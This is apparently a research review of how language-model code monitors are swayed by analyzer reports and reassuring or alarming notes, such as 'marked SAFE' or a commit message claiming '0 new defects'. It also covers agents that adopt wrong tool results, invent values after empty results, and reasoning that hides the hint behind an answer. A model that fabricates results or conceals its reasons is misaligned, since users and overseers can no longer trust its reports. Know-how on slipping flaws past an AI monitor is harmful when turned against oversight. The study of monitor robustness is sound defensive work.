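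Researchers at the AI company Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint and kept the cases where the hint made the model switch to the hinted option. The hints ranged from a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the option to grading code that showed it as the correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

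This limits what anyone can learn from a monitor's written reasoning. The clean report may have changed the verdict even if the reasoning never mentions it. Running the monitor on the same code with and without the report is a more dependable test.

### Wrong documents and wrong tool results

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on retrieved texts with altered facts, such as drug dosages and Olympic records. The models replaced their own correct answer with the false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth, and more often when they had low confidence in their own answer.

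Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, extended this to agents that call tools themselves. They tested 14 models with three tools and altered what each tool returned. A web search might name a former German chancellor as the current one. The second tool, another language model, might summarize a well-known neural network paper as using convolution when it uses attention. For the third tool, which runs code, they multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also reversed its sign.

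| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the wrong result | Adopted it after being right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries from a second model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column counts only items that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The code-execution problems were single operations, such as one multiplication or one logarithm. Four GPT models answered 85% to 94% of these problems correctly without the tool, yet adopted its wrong output on about half or more of the problems they could solve. Large, recent models also did this. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer about half the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they could answer correctly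 without the tool.

Some of this deference is sensible, because real calculators are almost never wrong and a model that gets one sum in seven wrong should usually use the calculator's result instead of its own. It is harder to defend adopting a number with the wrong sign, or an unrelated search answer such as "11" for the chancellor of Germany. The models adopted unrelated search answers in 12.6% of runs.

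Yang and colleagues tested two Qwen models with and without extended thinking, a comparison the anchoring study lacks. With thinking, the larger model adopted wrong search results in 58% of cases instead of 76%, and wrong code output in 19% instead of 38%. The smaller model also improved, though by less on code output. Thinking did not help either model keep a correct answer when given a false summary.

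A well-calibrated model would trust a tool less if it knew the tool was unreliable. The researchers added reliability labels to the altered search results and told six models to take the labels into account. Adoption was 75.4% with no label, 74.9% with "High" and 70.3% with "Low". If monitors respond this weakly, telling them that an analyzer misses most flaws will not change much.

Many models adopted a wrong result even though their reasoning mentioned a problem with it. When the two thinking Qwen models adopted a wrong code output, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result warned the user, and one model, Muse, produced most of those warnings. The pattern may not hold for two GPT models, whose reasoning mentioned a conflict in only 4% to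 15% of cases. However, their provider releases summaries instead of the full reasoning, and the summaries may have left the conflict out. Some of the film readers in the mammography study may also have noticed a problem and accepted the result anyway.

On arithmetic tasks, six models adopted 40.2% of wrong outputs when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. There was no such drop for search results and summaries. The setups also differed in which tools the model could use, so the tool call itself may not fully explain the difference.

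*ToolGate* (2026) gives a lower figure for an agent that answers questions about images. When the agent's answer was right before a tool call and the tool's output was wrong, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). That rate depends on which outputs count as wrong, and two automated rounds of labelling disagreed on at least one label for 35% of the cases.

Models notice a tool failure much more often when the tool reports an error than when it returns a plausible wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the wrong values raised the rate by only 32 points. Asking the agents to check each result made no difference. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an instruction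 to verify conflicting results with further tool calls helped somewhat, lowering adoption from 40% to 30% for code execution and from 75% to 70% for search.

### Empty results

An empty result, unlike a wrong value, gives the model nothing to copy, so the model has to decide what the absence means. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up exact values, such as a bank balance, with a tool that always failed. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the output could not support, including reading missing data as zero, or gave a false reason for declining. When instructed to base its answer on the tool's value, the model gave dishonest answers to 8.1% of empty results (seven of 86), 45.3% of redacted values and no explicit errors.

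Instructing the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before answering cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. A similar instruction would help a monitor recognise a crashed analyzer, but the wording would have to change. The version that Sethi and colleagues used counts every empty result as a failure, so a monitor that followed it literally would mark every clean report as a failed run.

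In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) directly compared an empty result with a misleading one. They took 557 questions and deleted the passages that answered them from a Wikipedia search index. An ordinary search tool then returns irrelevant passages, while theirs could return an empty list. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent answered "unknown" or an equivalent, for two standard question sets.

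| Agent | Natural Questions, irrelevant passages → empty list | HotpotQA, irrelevant passages → empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% → 85.6% | 12.3% → 96.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% → 25.3% | 40.7% → 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% → 2.3% | 2.3% → 3.3% |
| Search-R1 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

When the tool returned an empty list, Qwen3-8B mostly replied that it could not answer, while Sonnet 5.5 answered from memory, often correctly. Search-R1, a smaller model trained to use a search tool, made things up. In tests with a short refusal message, 72% of its wrong answers included reasoning that described findings the tool had never returned.

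Sonnet's behaviour would be welcome in a code monitor, which can ignore an empty report and still judge the code. But Chandradevan and colleagues had removed all yes/no questions. An empty list can look like a complete answer to a yes/no question such as "Does this function contain a vulnerability?", but not to a question about who wrote a novel.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In its experiment, 12 models queried commercial databases that return nothing when a search term isn't in the vendor's vocabulary. One search for people with the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 results, while the same search with "vice_president" returned zero results and no error. This zero is much like "0 findings" from an analyzer that has no rule for the flaw.

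Of 192 runs, 94 ended with a query that returned no rows. In 41% of those, the model told the user that no such records existed, and in 28% it did so without any hedge. In another 12%, it invented a figure. Only 11 of the 94 runs tried a different search term, and none found the right one. When a query returned real rows, the models did not claim that records were absent, so the empty result caused the claims. A different language model classified the runs, which covered only three vendors, and the researchers are affiliated with the company that runs the service they used to access the databases.

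These zeros were often obviously wrong. Some tasks asked about engineers or security staff at American companies, and a model could have rejected a zero from general knowledge alone. It could not reject a clean report on thirty lines of unfamiliar code that way, because many functions really have no vulnerabilities. This is a reason to expect a clean report to be at least as persuasive, though nobody has tested it.

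Two papers describe cases of the same mistake with other tools, but neither gives a rate for it. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash lacked the tool a task required and used another one. It then told the user that "there is no sign that a disbursement schedule has been posted", although the substitute returned no information about schedules. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a search tool returned at most five calendar events, as its description stated, but agents that received five assumed there were no more.

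An explicit assurance may affect models more than silence does. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents had to decide whether to act when a record they needed was missing. A requester's claim that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory affected the agents more than the missing record alone. Experiments that tell a monitor "this code is SAFE" may therefore overstate the effect of a clean analyzer report.

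### Checking a claim against the code

Most of these tasks gave the model no independent way to check the information it received. An agent that receives a null balance from a bank's system can't look up the balance elsewhere, and one that reads a false date in a document has only its memory to compare it with. A code monitor can check a static analyzer's result by reading the code.

Arithmetic is the best comparison because, as in code monitoring, the model could have worked out the answer itself. When a tool the models had called returned wrong numbers, they still gave up a third of their correct answers, so being able to check a result does not guarantee that a model will act on the check. When the user pasted in the same wrong numbers, the models nearly always ignored them. A monitor that runs the analyzer itself may therefore defer to it more than one in a review product that pastes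 scanner output into the prompt. Comparing runs where the monitor fetches a clean report with runs where the same report is pasted in would test this.

Finding a vulnerability is also much harder than multiplying two numbers. The 14 models solved 85% of the arithmetic problems unaided, whereas the models that Shahriar and colleagues tested could hardly tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Since models defer to supplied answers more readily when they are unsure, the low rate for pasted arithmetic probably understates how often they would defer in code review. To check a clean report, the monitor also has to review the whole function, just as it would without the report.

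## Reviewers told that code is bug-free or already marked safe

Two studies from 2026 gave language models code to review along with an assurance that the code was safe, though neither used a clean static analyzer report. In both studies, some models flagged far fewer vulnerable programs after reading the assurance. It is less clear whether those models had been finding the vulnerabilities without it. If they had been flagging programs without identifying the vulnerabilities, the drop in flags doesn't mean they detected fewer of them.

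### Asking a model to confirm that code is bug-free

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 247 source files with known vulnerabilities and 250 patched files. The files were in C, PHP and JavaScript, and the vulnerabilities included SQL injection and reads or writes beyond the end of a memory buffer. The models were given each file's contents but not its name or project. They had to label the code as vulnerable or not and, if it was vulnerable, give the line, copy the faulty code and explain the problem.

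The researchers gave each file to the model with five different opening statements. The neutral one asked for a review. In the two weak versions, the user suspected a security issue or believed the code was secure. The two strong versions stated as fact that the code had a particular type of vulnerability, or that it "has been reviewed and is free of" that type. The strong bug-free version ended by asking the model to confirm this.

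| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged, strong bug-free prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% |

These models are old, and most are the small, cheap ones in their families. The researchers chose them because a company reviewing code at scale could afford them. The paper's latest version adds Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are more capable but also no longer current.

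One sentence in the prompt made GPT-4o-mini stop flagging nearly all the vulnerable files it had flagged before. It probably hadn't been recognizing the vulnerabilities in those files, because the models flagged most of the patched files too. With the neutral prompt, Haiku flagged 68.4% of the patched files, the same rate as on the vulnerable ones, and the other models flagged between 88% and about 97%. Most of the models were close to answering "vulnerable" for every file, which would have given them a perfect detection rate on this test.

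A patched file can still be unsafe, because the patch removes only one known vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 of the flags on patched files by hand and found that 181 were false. The rest, about a quarter, pointed to real bugs that developers fixed later, such as a buffer overflow in the image library OpenJPEG. For Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. The researchers could not rule out that the models remembered some of this code from training. Still, the flag rate on patched files overstates the rate of false alarms, especially for Opus 4.5, the best model.

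Many of the false flags came from misreading the code. The model missed a check in 40% of them and misdescribed what the code does in 39%. Opus 4.5, for example, reported an overflow in the expression `(MagickSizeType) width*height` from the image program ImageMagick, as if the program multiplied first and then converted the result to a 64-bit number. In C, the conversion applies to `width` before the multiplication, so the product is already 64-bit.

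### Counting only the flaws that the models identified

A better measure of how much the assurance hurt performance is the number of vulnerabilities the model identified correctly in both its verdict and its explanation. This matters beyond one study, since Liu and Gao cite other work in which correct verdicts often came with invented or unverifiable reasoning. The following counts, out of 247, are converted from the published percentages for two of the models.

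| Model and prompt | Vulnerable files flagged | Actual vulnerability identified | Flagged for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, neutral | 240 | 77 | 163 |
| GPT-4o-mini, strong bug-free | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, neutral | 236 | 100 | 136 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, strong bug-free | 196 | 91 | 105 |

GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell by 94 percentage points, but its rate of correct identification fell by only 28, from 31.2% to 3.2%. Gemini's rates fell by 16 and 4 points. In both models, at least 70% of the net drop in detections came from flags that had not identified the vulnerability. The assurance did little harm to Gemini, which still identified 91 vulnerabilities, down from 100.

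GPT-4o-mini still does badly after the same correction. Its correct identifications fell from 77 to 8, a loss of 90%, when the prompt said the code was fine. The correction does make the absolute loss smaller, because the model's initial detection rate was much lower than "97.2%" implies.

Both models dropped a larger share of their wrong flags than of their right ones. GPT-4o-mini dropped 99% of its wrong flags and 90% of its right ones, and Gemini dropped 23% and 9%. A model that had simply become less willing to flag code would produce this pattern if it was more confident about the flaws it had correctly identified. The two newer Claude models also fit this pattern, since the share of their flags with a correct explanation rose from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet 4.5.

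The rise may also occur because the strong bug-free prompt names the type of vulnerability that the file contains. Telling a model that a file has no SQL injection, when it does, is a false assurance, but it also reveals which flaw to look for. Some of the surviving flags may be correct because of this hint. A prompt that denied all vulnerabilities without naming one would separate the two effects.

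Another problem is that "please confirm" is a request for agreement, and a model trained to follow instructions may agree without having formed any view of the code. The drop would then reflect obedience as well as belief. An analyzer's output contains no such request for agreement.

Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the models were especially susceptible to being told that code was bug-free. They may be right, but the models already flagged nearly every file with the neutral prompt, so the alarming prompts could hardly raise the rate. On the patched files, most models barely responded to the alarming prompts. Haiku, whose rate had room to rise, flagged fewer patched files when the user suspected a bug and more when the prompt stated that there was one. A test on models that flag about half of the files with the neutral prompt would leave the rate as much room to rise as to fall.

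### A verdict from an earlier analysis

Shahriar and colleagues asked the model to review the code and decide whether it was safe or vulnerable, rather than asking it to agree. A neutral prompt contained only that request. The other prompts first gave one of two reassuring descriptions of the code ("marked SAFE" or "passed the pre-merge security checks") or its alarming counterpart ("marked VULNERABLE" or "did not pass").

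They tested eight models, five open-weight and three commercial (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The main test used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each. Every function appeared with every label, so the labels carried no information about the code, though the models had no way to detect this. The researchers also ran the prompts on 1,242 vulnerable Java samples and 970 vulnerable Python samples, which had no repaired versions.

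The table shows the share of vulnerable functions flagged, then the share of repaired functions flagged. Some of the repaired-function figures for Claude and Gemini are reconstructed from the paper's other results.

| Model | No cue | "Marked SAFE" | "Passed" the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% / 91% | 82% / 81% | 83% / 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52% / 49% | 28% / 23% | 29% / 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% / 28% | 20% / 18% | 36% / 31% |
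| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% / 38% | 21% / 20% | 35% / 34% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% / 83% | 85% / 88% | 72% / 72% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90% / 86% | 90% / 89% | 94% / 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 61% / 51% | 71% / 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 80% | 88% / 80% | 89% / 74% |

After a SAFE verdict, the detection rate fell in six of the eight models, and the average fall across all eight was 9.5 points. That drop is meaningful but far smaller than GPT-4o-mini's in the other study. Here the models are newer, the code samples are single functions, and the prompt doesn't ask for confirmation. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

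Mistral and GPT 5.2 did not respond as expected. Mistral flagged slightly more of the vulnerable functions after a SAFE verdict and fewer after a VULNERABLE one (76% instead of 82%). With the softer wording, it flagged fewer functions that had "passed" and more that had not, as expected. The SAFE verdict did not affect GPT 5.2, but the VULNERABLE one lowered its detection rate from 90% to 81%. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that an explicit accusation makes GPT treat the label as suspect, but they leave the cause open. The meaning of a cue doesn't reliably predict whether it will raise or lower detection, so anyone deploying a monitor would have to test the specific model and wording.

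For each model and wording, the researchers compared verdicts on the same functions under the reassuring and alarming versions. Of the 144 differences, 133 were statistically significant, so the shifts are not random variation between runs. That count covers all three programming languages and also two other kinds of cue, the author's reputation and the way the prompt described the task. But none of the tests compares reassurance with no cue, which is the comparison that matters for the effect of a clean report.

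### Separating leaning from discrimination

A cue can change a monitor's leaning, its discrimination (how well it tells vulnerable code from safe code), or both. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes/no judgments, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of vulnerable functions flagged and *F* the share of repaired functions flagged. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad b = \frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

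where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination is *d′*, which is 0 when the model flags both kinds of function equally often. A reviewer that flags 90% of vulnerable functions and 10% of repaired ones has a *d′* of 2.6. Leaning is *b*, which is positive when the model tends to flag and negative when it tends not to. (Textbooks usually reverse the sign and call it the criterion.)

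Applying this to the published rates for two of the models gives:

| Model and cue | Discrimination, *d′* | Leaning, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, no cue | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3, "marked SAFE" | 0.16 | −0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no cue | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, "marked SAFE" | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, "passed" the checks | 0.09 | 0.50 |

For the SAFE verdict, these figures agree with Shahriar and colleagues, who compare the cues to a volume knob for flagging. Llama 3.3 became much less likely to flag any function but was no worse at telling the two kinds apart. Claude also became less likely to flag functions, and its ability to tell them apart did not change. The program committee of the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy called this central finding convincing in its review of the paper.

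The finding convincingly describes what happened to the flags, but it is weaker as a claim about how the models work, because most of them could barely tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones even without the cue. With no cue, the eight models flagged on average about 4 points more of the vulnerable functions than of the repaired ones. With the SAFE cue, the gap was about 3 points.

Claude and Gemini are the exceptions, with initial gaps of 10 and 12 points, so their results deserve more attention than the average. Claude's gap persisted under the SAFE verdict, but when told that the code had passed its checks, Claude flagged slightly fewer vulnerable functions and more repaired ones. Its leaning hardly changed, but its discrimination fell by two-thirds. With 435 pairs, this could be noise, and Gemini's gap grew from about 12 to about 15 points. But the regression line that the paper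 relies on would not reveal a drop like Claude's, because the much larger changes in leaning determine the slope.

The other cues offer better evidence that a model's readiness to flag code can change without any new information about the code. One prompt said that "correctly identifying safe code keeps the development pipeline running smoothly" and prevents delays from false alarms. It made no claim about the function, yet detection fell by 25 points on average, more than twice the fall after SAFE. Llama 3.3 went from flagging 52% of vulnerable functions to 11%, and from 49% of repaired ones to 7%. Some of this is defensible, since a reviewer told that false alarms cause delays ought to raise fewer of them. Still, the result shows that detection can fall sharply without the model holding any belief about whether an earlier check was right.

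Shahriar and colleagues also examined the explanations models gave when a cue made them flag more code. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when told that a principal security engineer had written them. It identified the real flaw in two of the nine and was partly right about two more. In one function, an input file with duplicate names could crash the program, but GPT 5.2 reported a dangling pointer that did not exist. The extra detections were therefore mostly lucky guesses, as one would expect if the cue had changed only the model's readiness to flag code. However, nine functions from one model are weak evidence, and the prompt limited each explanation to ten words.

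A change in leaning can still do harm or good, depending on how much of the code is unsafe. Suppose Claude reviewed 1,000 changes, 100 of them unsafe, at the rates in the table. With a SAFE label on every change, it would miss 12 more unsafe ones and raise 110 fewer false alarms. Some teams would gladly accept that tradeoff, but they could also get it by asking the model to report only serious concerns, without letting whoever can write "SAFE" in the prompt control the threshold.

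### From a stated verdict to a passed check

"Marked SAFE" is a conclusion about the whole function. "Passed the pre-merge security checks" is weaker, because it means only that some unnamed checks found no problems, and the reader has to judge how much they covered. A clean report is weaker still. It means that a particular tool produced no alerts, which neither approves the code nor rules out any kind of flaw. If the strength of the claim matters, the effect should be smaller for the second wording than for the first, and smallest for a clean report.

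According to Shahriar and colleagues, softening the verdict to a passed check reduced the reassuring cue's effect on detection by 62.7%, from an average of 11.1 points to 4.1, in five of the six models that responded as expected. Softening the alarming cue in the same way did not reduce its effect. The 4.1-point average overstates the softer reassuring cue's effect because it ignores direction, and DeepSeek's detection rate rose when it was told the code had passed. If that change is counted as a rise, the average fall in detection is 2.8 points.

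The Java and Python results are more surprising. This table gives the average change in detection rate from the neutral prompt across all eight models, and how many models' rates fell.

| Vulnerable code | "Marked SAFE" | "Passed" the checks |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | −9.5 points (6 of 8 fell) | −5.4 points (6 of 8 fell) |
| Java | −2.1 points (6 of 8 fell) | +1.2 points (3 of 8 fell) |
| Python | −4.3 points (5 of 8 fell) | +0.7 points (3 of 8 fell) |

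Being told that Java or Python code had passed its security checks made most of the models slightly more likely to flag it. For GPT 5.2, the rise was 8.7 points in Java and 7.4 in Python. The paper's main results don't show this because they report the difference in flagging between "passed" and "did not pass", which averaged 10.4 points in Java. Nearly all of that difference came from telling the models that the code did not pass.

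We can't safely conclude that a passed check makes models more careful, because the neutral prompt has no extra sentence, and almost any extra sentence seems to raise the flag rate for some models. Claude flagged 73% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions with the neutral prompt, 83% when the prompt said a principal security engineer had written them, and 82% when it said a junior developer had. The words "security checks" might also raise the flag rate by reminding the model what to look for, which would partly cancel any reassurance from "passed". A fairer control would say that the code had gone through the same checks without giving the result.

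Any future test of clean reports will face this problem, because adding an analyzer's output changes the prompt's length and subject as well as the evidence. Comparing prompts with and without a report therefore mixes these effects. Comparing a clean report with one whose results are marked "pending" would help isolate the effect of "0 findings".

Some models did relax, although the averages don't show it. Llama 3.3's detection rate fell by 23 points in C and C++ when the code had passed its checks, almost the same drop as after an explicit SAFE, and by 7 or 8 points in the other two languages. Mistral's rate fell in all three. A detection rate can also stay nearly the same while individual verdicts change in opposite directions. When the researchers changed only the author's rank, Claude's rate moved by less than a point, but 27 of its verdicts on vulnerable functions changed, 12 in one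 direction and 15 in the other.

These results make it unlikely that "0 findings" would have as large an effect on most of these models as the one seen in GPT-4o-mini. They don't rule out an effect, because neither wording names a tool, and naming CodeQL may influence a model more than mentioning unspecified checks. Shahriar and colleagues did pair "0 new defects" with the name of a real analyzer, but in a simulated attack where a malicious contributor had written the claim into a commit message.

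### Which flaws the models gave up

If the models used a reassuring verdict sensibly, they would mainly become less suspicious of flaws with a recognisable pattern, which automated analysis detects best. Shahriar and colleagues sorted the 14 most common types of vulnerability in their C and C++ functions into two groups. Finding eight of the types, including division by zero and using memory after it has been freed, requires the reader to follow values or the state of the program. The other six, including writing outside a buffer and freeing the same memory twice, often have recognisable signs in the code.

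The verdicts affected detection more for flaws that require reasoning than for flaws with recognisable signs. Changing the label from SAFE to VULNERABLE shifted detection by 19.7 points for the first group and 12.6 points for the second. The shifts between passed and failed checks were 13.9 and 8.3 points, respectively. The researchers think the models are less certain about flaws that require reasoning, so their answers are easier to change. That fits a change in how readily the models call code vulnerable, which would mostly affect borderline cases.

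Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect. In the four models for which the paper gives figures, detection with no cue was already 91% for flaws with recognisable signs and 79% for the others, so an alarming label had less room to raise the first figure. Some types of flaw also had few examples, and sorting the types into two groups took judgment; two researchers did it separately and disagreed on one type. Even so, a reviewer that understands its tools would show the opposite pattern.

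## False assurances and false alarms compared on the same functions

A model can't tell from a function's code whether the function passed its security checks, but if a note cites a line of code, the model can check the note against that line. Liu and Gao used notes of this kind in an October 2026 preprint, which is probably the closest published test of how code monitors treat analyzer output. They gave models true and false analyzer notes about the same operations in the same functions, and some of the false notes were reassuring while others were alarming. They never gave a model an empty report, so the results are only indirect evidence about clean reports.

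### The notes and the functions

One of the functions, from gpac, reads a number called `pps_id` from video data and uses it to pick an entry in an array. The function rejects a `pps_id` that is too large but accepts a negative one, which makes the program reach outside the array and crash. This flaw appears to be *CVE-2021-30022* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

The analyzer's note on that array access has a "holds here" part, which lists what the function guarantees (`pps_id` is at most 255), and a "concern" part, which lists what it doesn't guarantee (`pps_id` is not negative). The model receives up to twelve such notes per function, starting with those that contain a concern.

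A legend above the notes describes the analysis as "exact for this function's code" but adds that it ignores callers and called functions. The prompt therefore gave the models a reason to trust the notes, and a model that believed a false one was partly following the prompt. Because the analysis ignores callers, a concern in the notes doesn't establish that the code is unsafe. A model can accept that the function never rejects negative numbers and still call it safe by assuming the caller has already rejected them. If it instead accepts a false assurance that the check exists, it has no reason left to suspect the access that the check would protect.

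The functions come from PrimeVul, which Shahriar and colleagues also used. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) assembled it from four older collections of security fixes and describe it in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They labelled a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if NVD's description pointed to it. When they checked samples of 50 by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. In the dataset's paired part, each vulnerable function comes with its patched version, and the two share at least 80% of their text, so a model that reacts to the general look of the code will give both the same verdict.

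Liu and Gao selected 187 pairs from 60 projects for their main set. They kept functions of at most 150 lines with flaws that an analyzer could detect within a single function, such as writing outside a buffer or using a null pointer. They gave the model one function at a time, with its project and file name, and required it to reason step by step before answering "vulnerable" or "safe". They varied only the notes.

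| Condition | Notes given to the model | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | None | 374 |
| All true notes | Everything the analyzer reported | 374 |
| Relevant true notes | Only notes about operations near the fix | 189 |
| Other true notes | Only notes with concerns about operations away from the fix | 183 |
| False assurance | Vulnerable versions only: invented guarantees in place of the concerns near the fix | 83 |
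| False alarm | Patched versions only: a claim that an existing check is missing or doesn't protect the operation | 97 |

To create the false assurances, the researchers replaced every concern near the fix with a guarantee that cited a line. In the gpac function, the note cited line 12 as the check for negative numbers, although that line only returns an error code. To create the false alarms, they put any concerns that the patch had resolved back on the patched version and deleted the notes that contradicted them. If the patch hadn't resolved any concerns, they picked a real check, near the fix where possible, and stated that it didn't protect the operation. A careful reader could refute any of these notes from the function alone.

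Constructed notes are less realistic, because production analyzers phrase their output differently and make different mistakes. But the researchers could not have used a production tool to change whether a note was true while leaving the code alone. They also point out that real incorrect guarantees may be harder to refute than theirs, in which case the experiment understates the problem.

### How the notes changed the verdicts

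True notes from the analyzer hardly improved accuracy. Showing deepseek-chat (DeepSeek's flash model with reasoning off) everything the analyzer reported raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to +7). The result was the same for deepseek-flash, the same model with reasoning on. Showing only the notes about the relevant operations raised accuracy by 6 points for deepseek-chat and 4 for deepseek-flash, but neither gain was statistically significant.

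False notes had larger effects. The table compares them with relevant true notes on the same functions. The figures cover 83 vulnerable and 67 patched functions for most models, but only 29 and 28 for the larger deepseek-v4-pro because it was slow to run.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found, true notes → false assurances | Patched functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
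| deepseek-flash | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

Given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught one that it had missed. If the notes made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 1.2% of the time. Given false alarms, the model cleared eight patched functions that it had flagged with true notes and flagged none that it had cleared, although the alarms should have made it flag more. Apparently the model looked at the operation, found the check described as missing, and became more confident that the function was safe than when a true note listed the check.

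Liu and Gao then ran seven more models. False assurances lowered detection by 19 points in both glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 in qwen3.7-flash and 13 in qwen3.7-max. Each of these four drops is statistically significant on its own, but only the two 19-point drops would remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven models. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

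The size of the drop also depends on the sample. qwen-plus appeared unaffected on the 83 functions in the table, but on 141 new ones its detection fell from 89% to 78%. deepseek-chat's detection fell by 11 points on the first set and by 6 on the new one, where the drop was not significant. When the researchers pooled all the functions each model had audited, detection fell by 8 points for both. They decided to pool after seeing the results, but 8 points is probably a better estimate for these two models than either extreme.

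All these drops are relative to true notes, and the true note on a vulnerable function usually identifies the flaw, as in the gpac example, where the note is that nothing stops `pps_id` from being negative. Replacing it with a false assurance removes correct information about the flaw and adds a false claim. Relevant true notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points over no notes. That gain was not significant and covers a somewhat different set of functions, but if it is real, around half of the 11-point drop could come from losing the correct information.

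A team deciding whether to show a monitor any analyzer output would learn more from comparing false assurances with no notes. The researchers did not run the seven additional models without notes, so it is unknown whether false assurances made those models perform worse than they would have with no analyzer.

### Measuring movement towards a claim

Accuracy is an awkward way to compare how readily false notes change models' answers. Suppose a model flags 95 of 100 patched functions when given true notes. Even if false alarms led it to flag the other five, its accuracy would fall by only five points. Suppose a second model flags 40 of the 100 when given true notes, and false alarms lead it to flag a quarter of the remaining 60. Its accuracy falls by 15 points, three times as much as the first model's, even though false alarms changed a much smaller share of the answers they could have changed.

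Liu and Gao instead measure how far verdicts move towards what the false note claims. On vulnerable functions, the assurance shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{as}} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})$$

and on patched functions, the alarm shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{al}} = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})$$

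The asymmetry is the difference between them:

$$A = \Delta_{\text{as}} - \Delta_{\text{al}}$$

A shift of +1 means the false notes changed every verdict to match their claim, and a negative shift means they moved verdicts away from it. *A* is positive when false assurances move verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms do. For deepseek-chat, the assurance shift is roughly +0.08, a little less than the fall in detection because two of the ten functions that were no longer detected received no verdict. The alarm shift is −0.12, so *A* is about +0.2.

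This measure only partly solves the problem with accuracy. Apart from missing verdicts, each shift is the change in accuracy with its sign reversed. The model that flags 95 of 100 patched functions can still have an alarm shift of no more than +0.05, however strongly false alarms influence it. If false assurances also swayed it, *A* would be large and positive even though the model relied on both kinds of note equally. The researchers concede that the size of *A* depends on how much room a model's leaning leaves for a shift in each direction.

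Noise can distort a comparison that counts only the verdicts a false note could have changed. Qwen-plus had correctly cleared 21 patched functions, and false alarms made five of those verdicts wrong (24%). But they also made ten of its 46 wrong verdicts correct (22%). A model that changed about a quarter of its answers at random would give similar figures, so the 24% is not clear evidence of deference. Liu and Gao had tried to test another explanation with rates of this kind, but dropped them after finding that harmless changes to the prompt produced similar rates.

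A model that already flags nearly everything has little room to flag more after an alarm. That can explain a small alarm shift but not a negative one, so the negative shifts are the more persuasive part of the result.

False assurances and false alarms both reduced the number of functions flagged, which leaves another possibility open. A model would produce that pattern, and a positive *A*, if it became more lenient whenever its notes contradicted the code, even without giving assurances more weight than alarms. To distinguish between these explanations, we have to look at what the models wrote about the notes.

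### The replication and its exceptions

The researchers defined the measure after seeing results from the first four configurations. They then predicted in writing that the average *A* would be positive in seven new models. The same document specified the models, the data and the analysis, and they recorded digital fingerprints of it and of the analysis script. They published all this only after collecting the data, so outsiders have to trust their account of the order of events.

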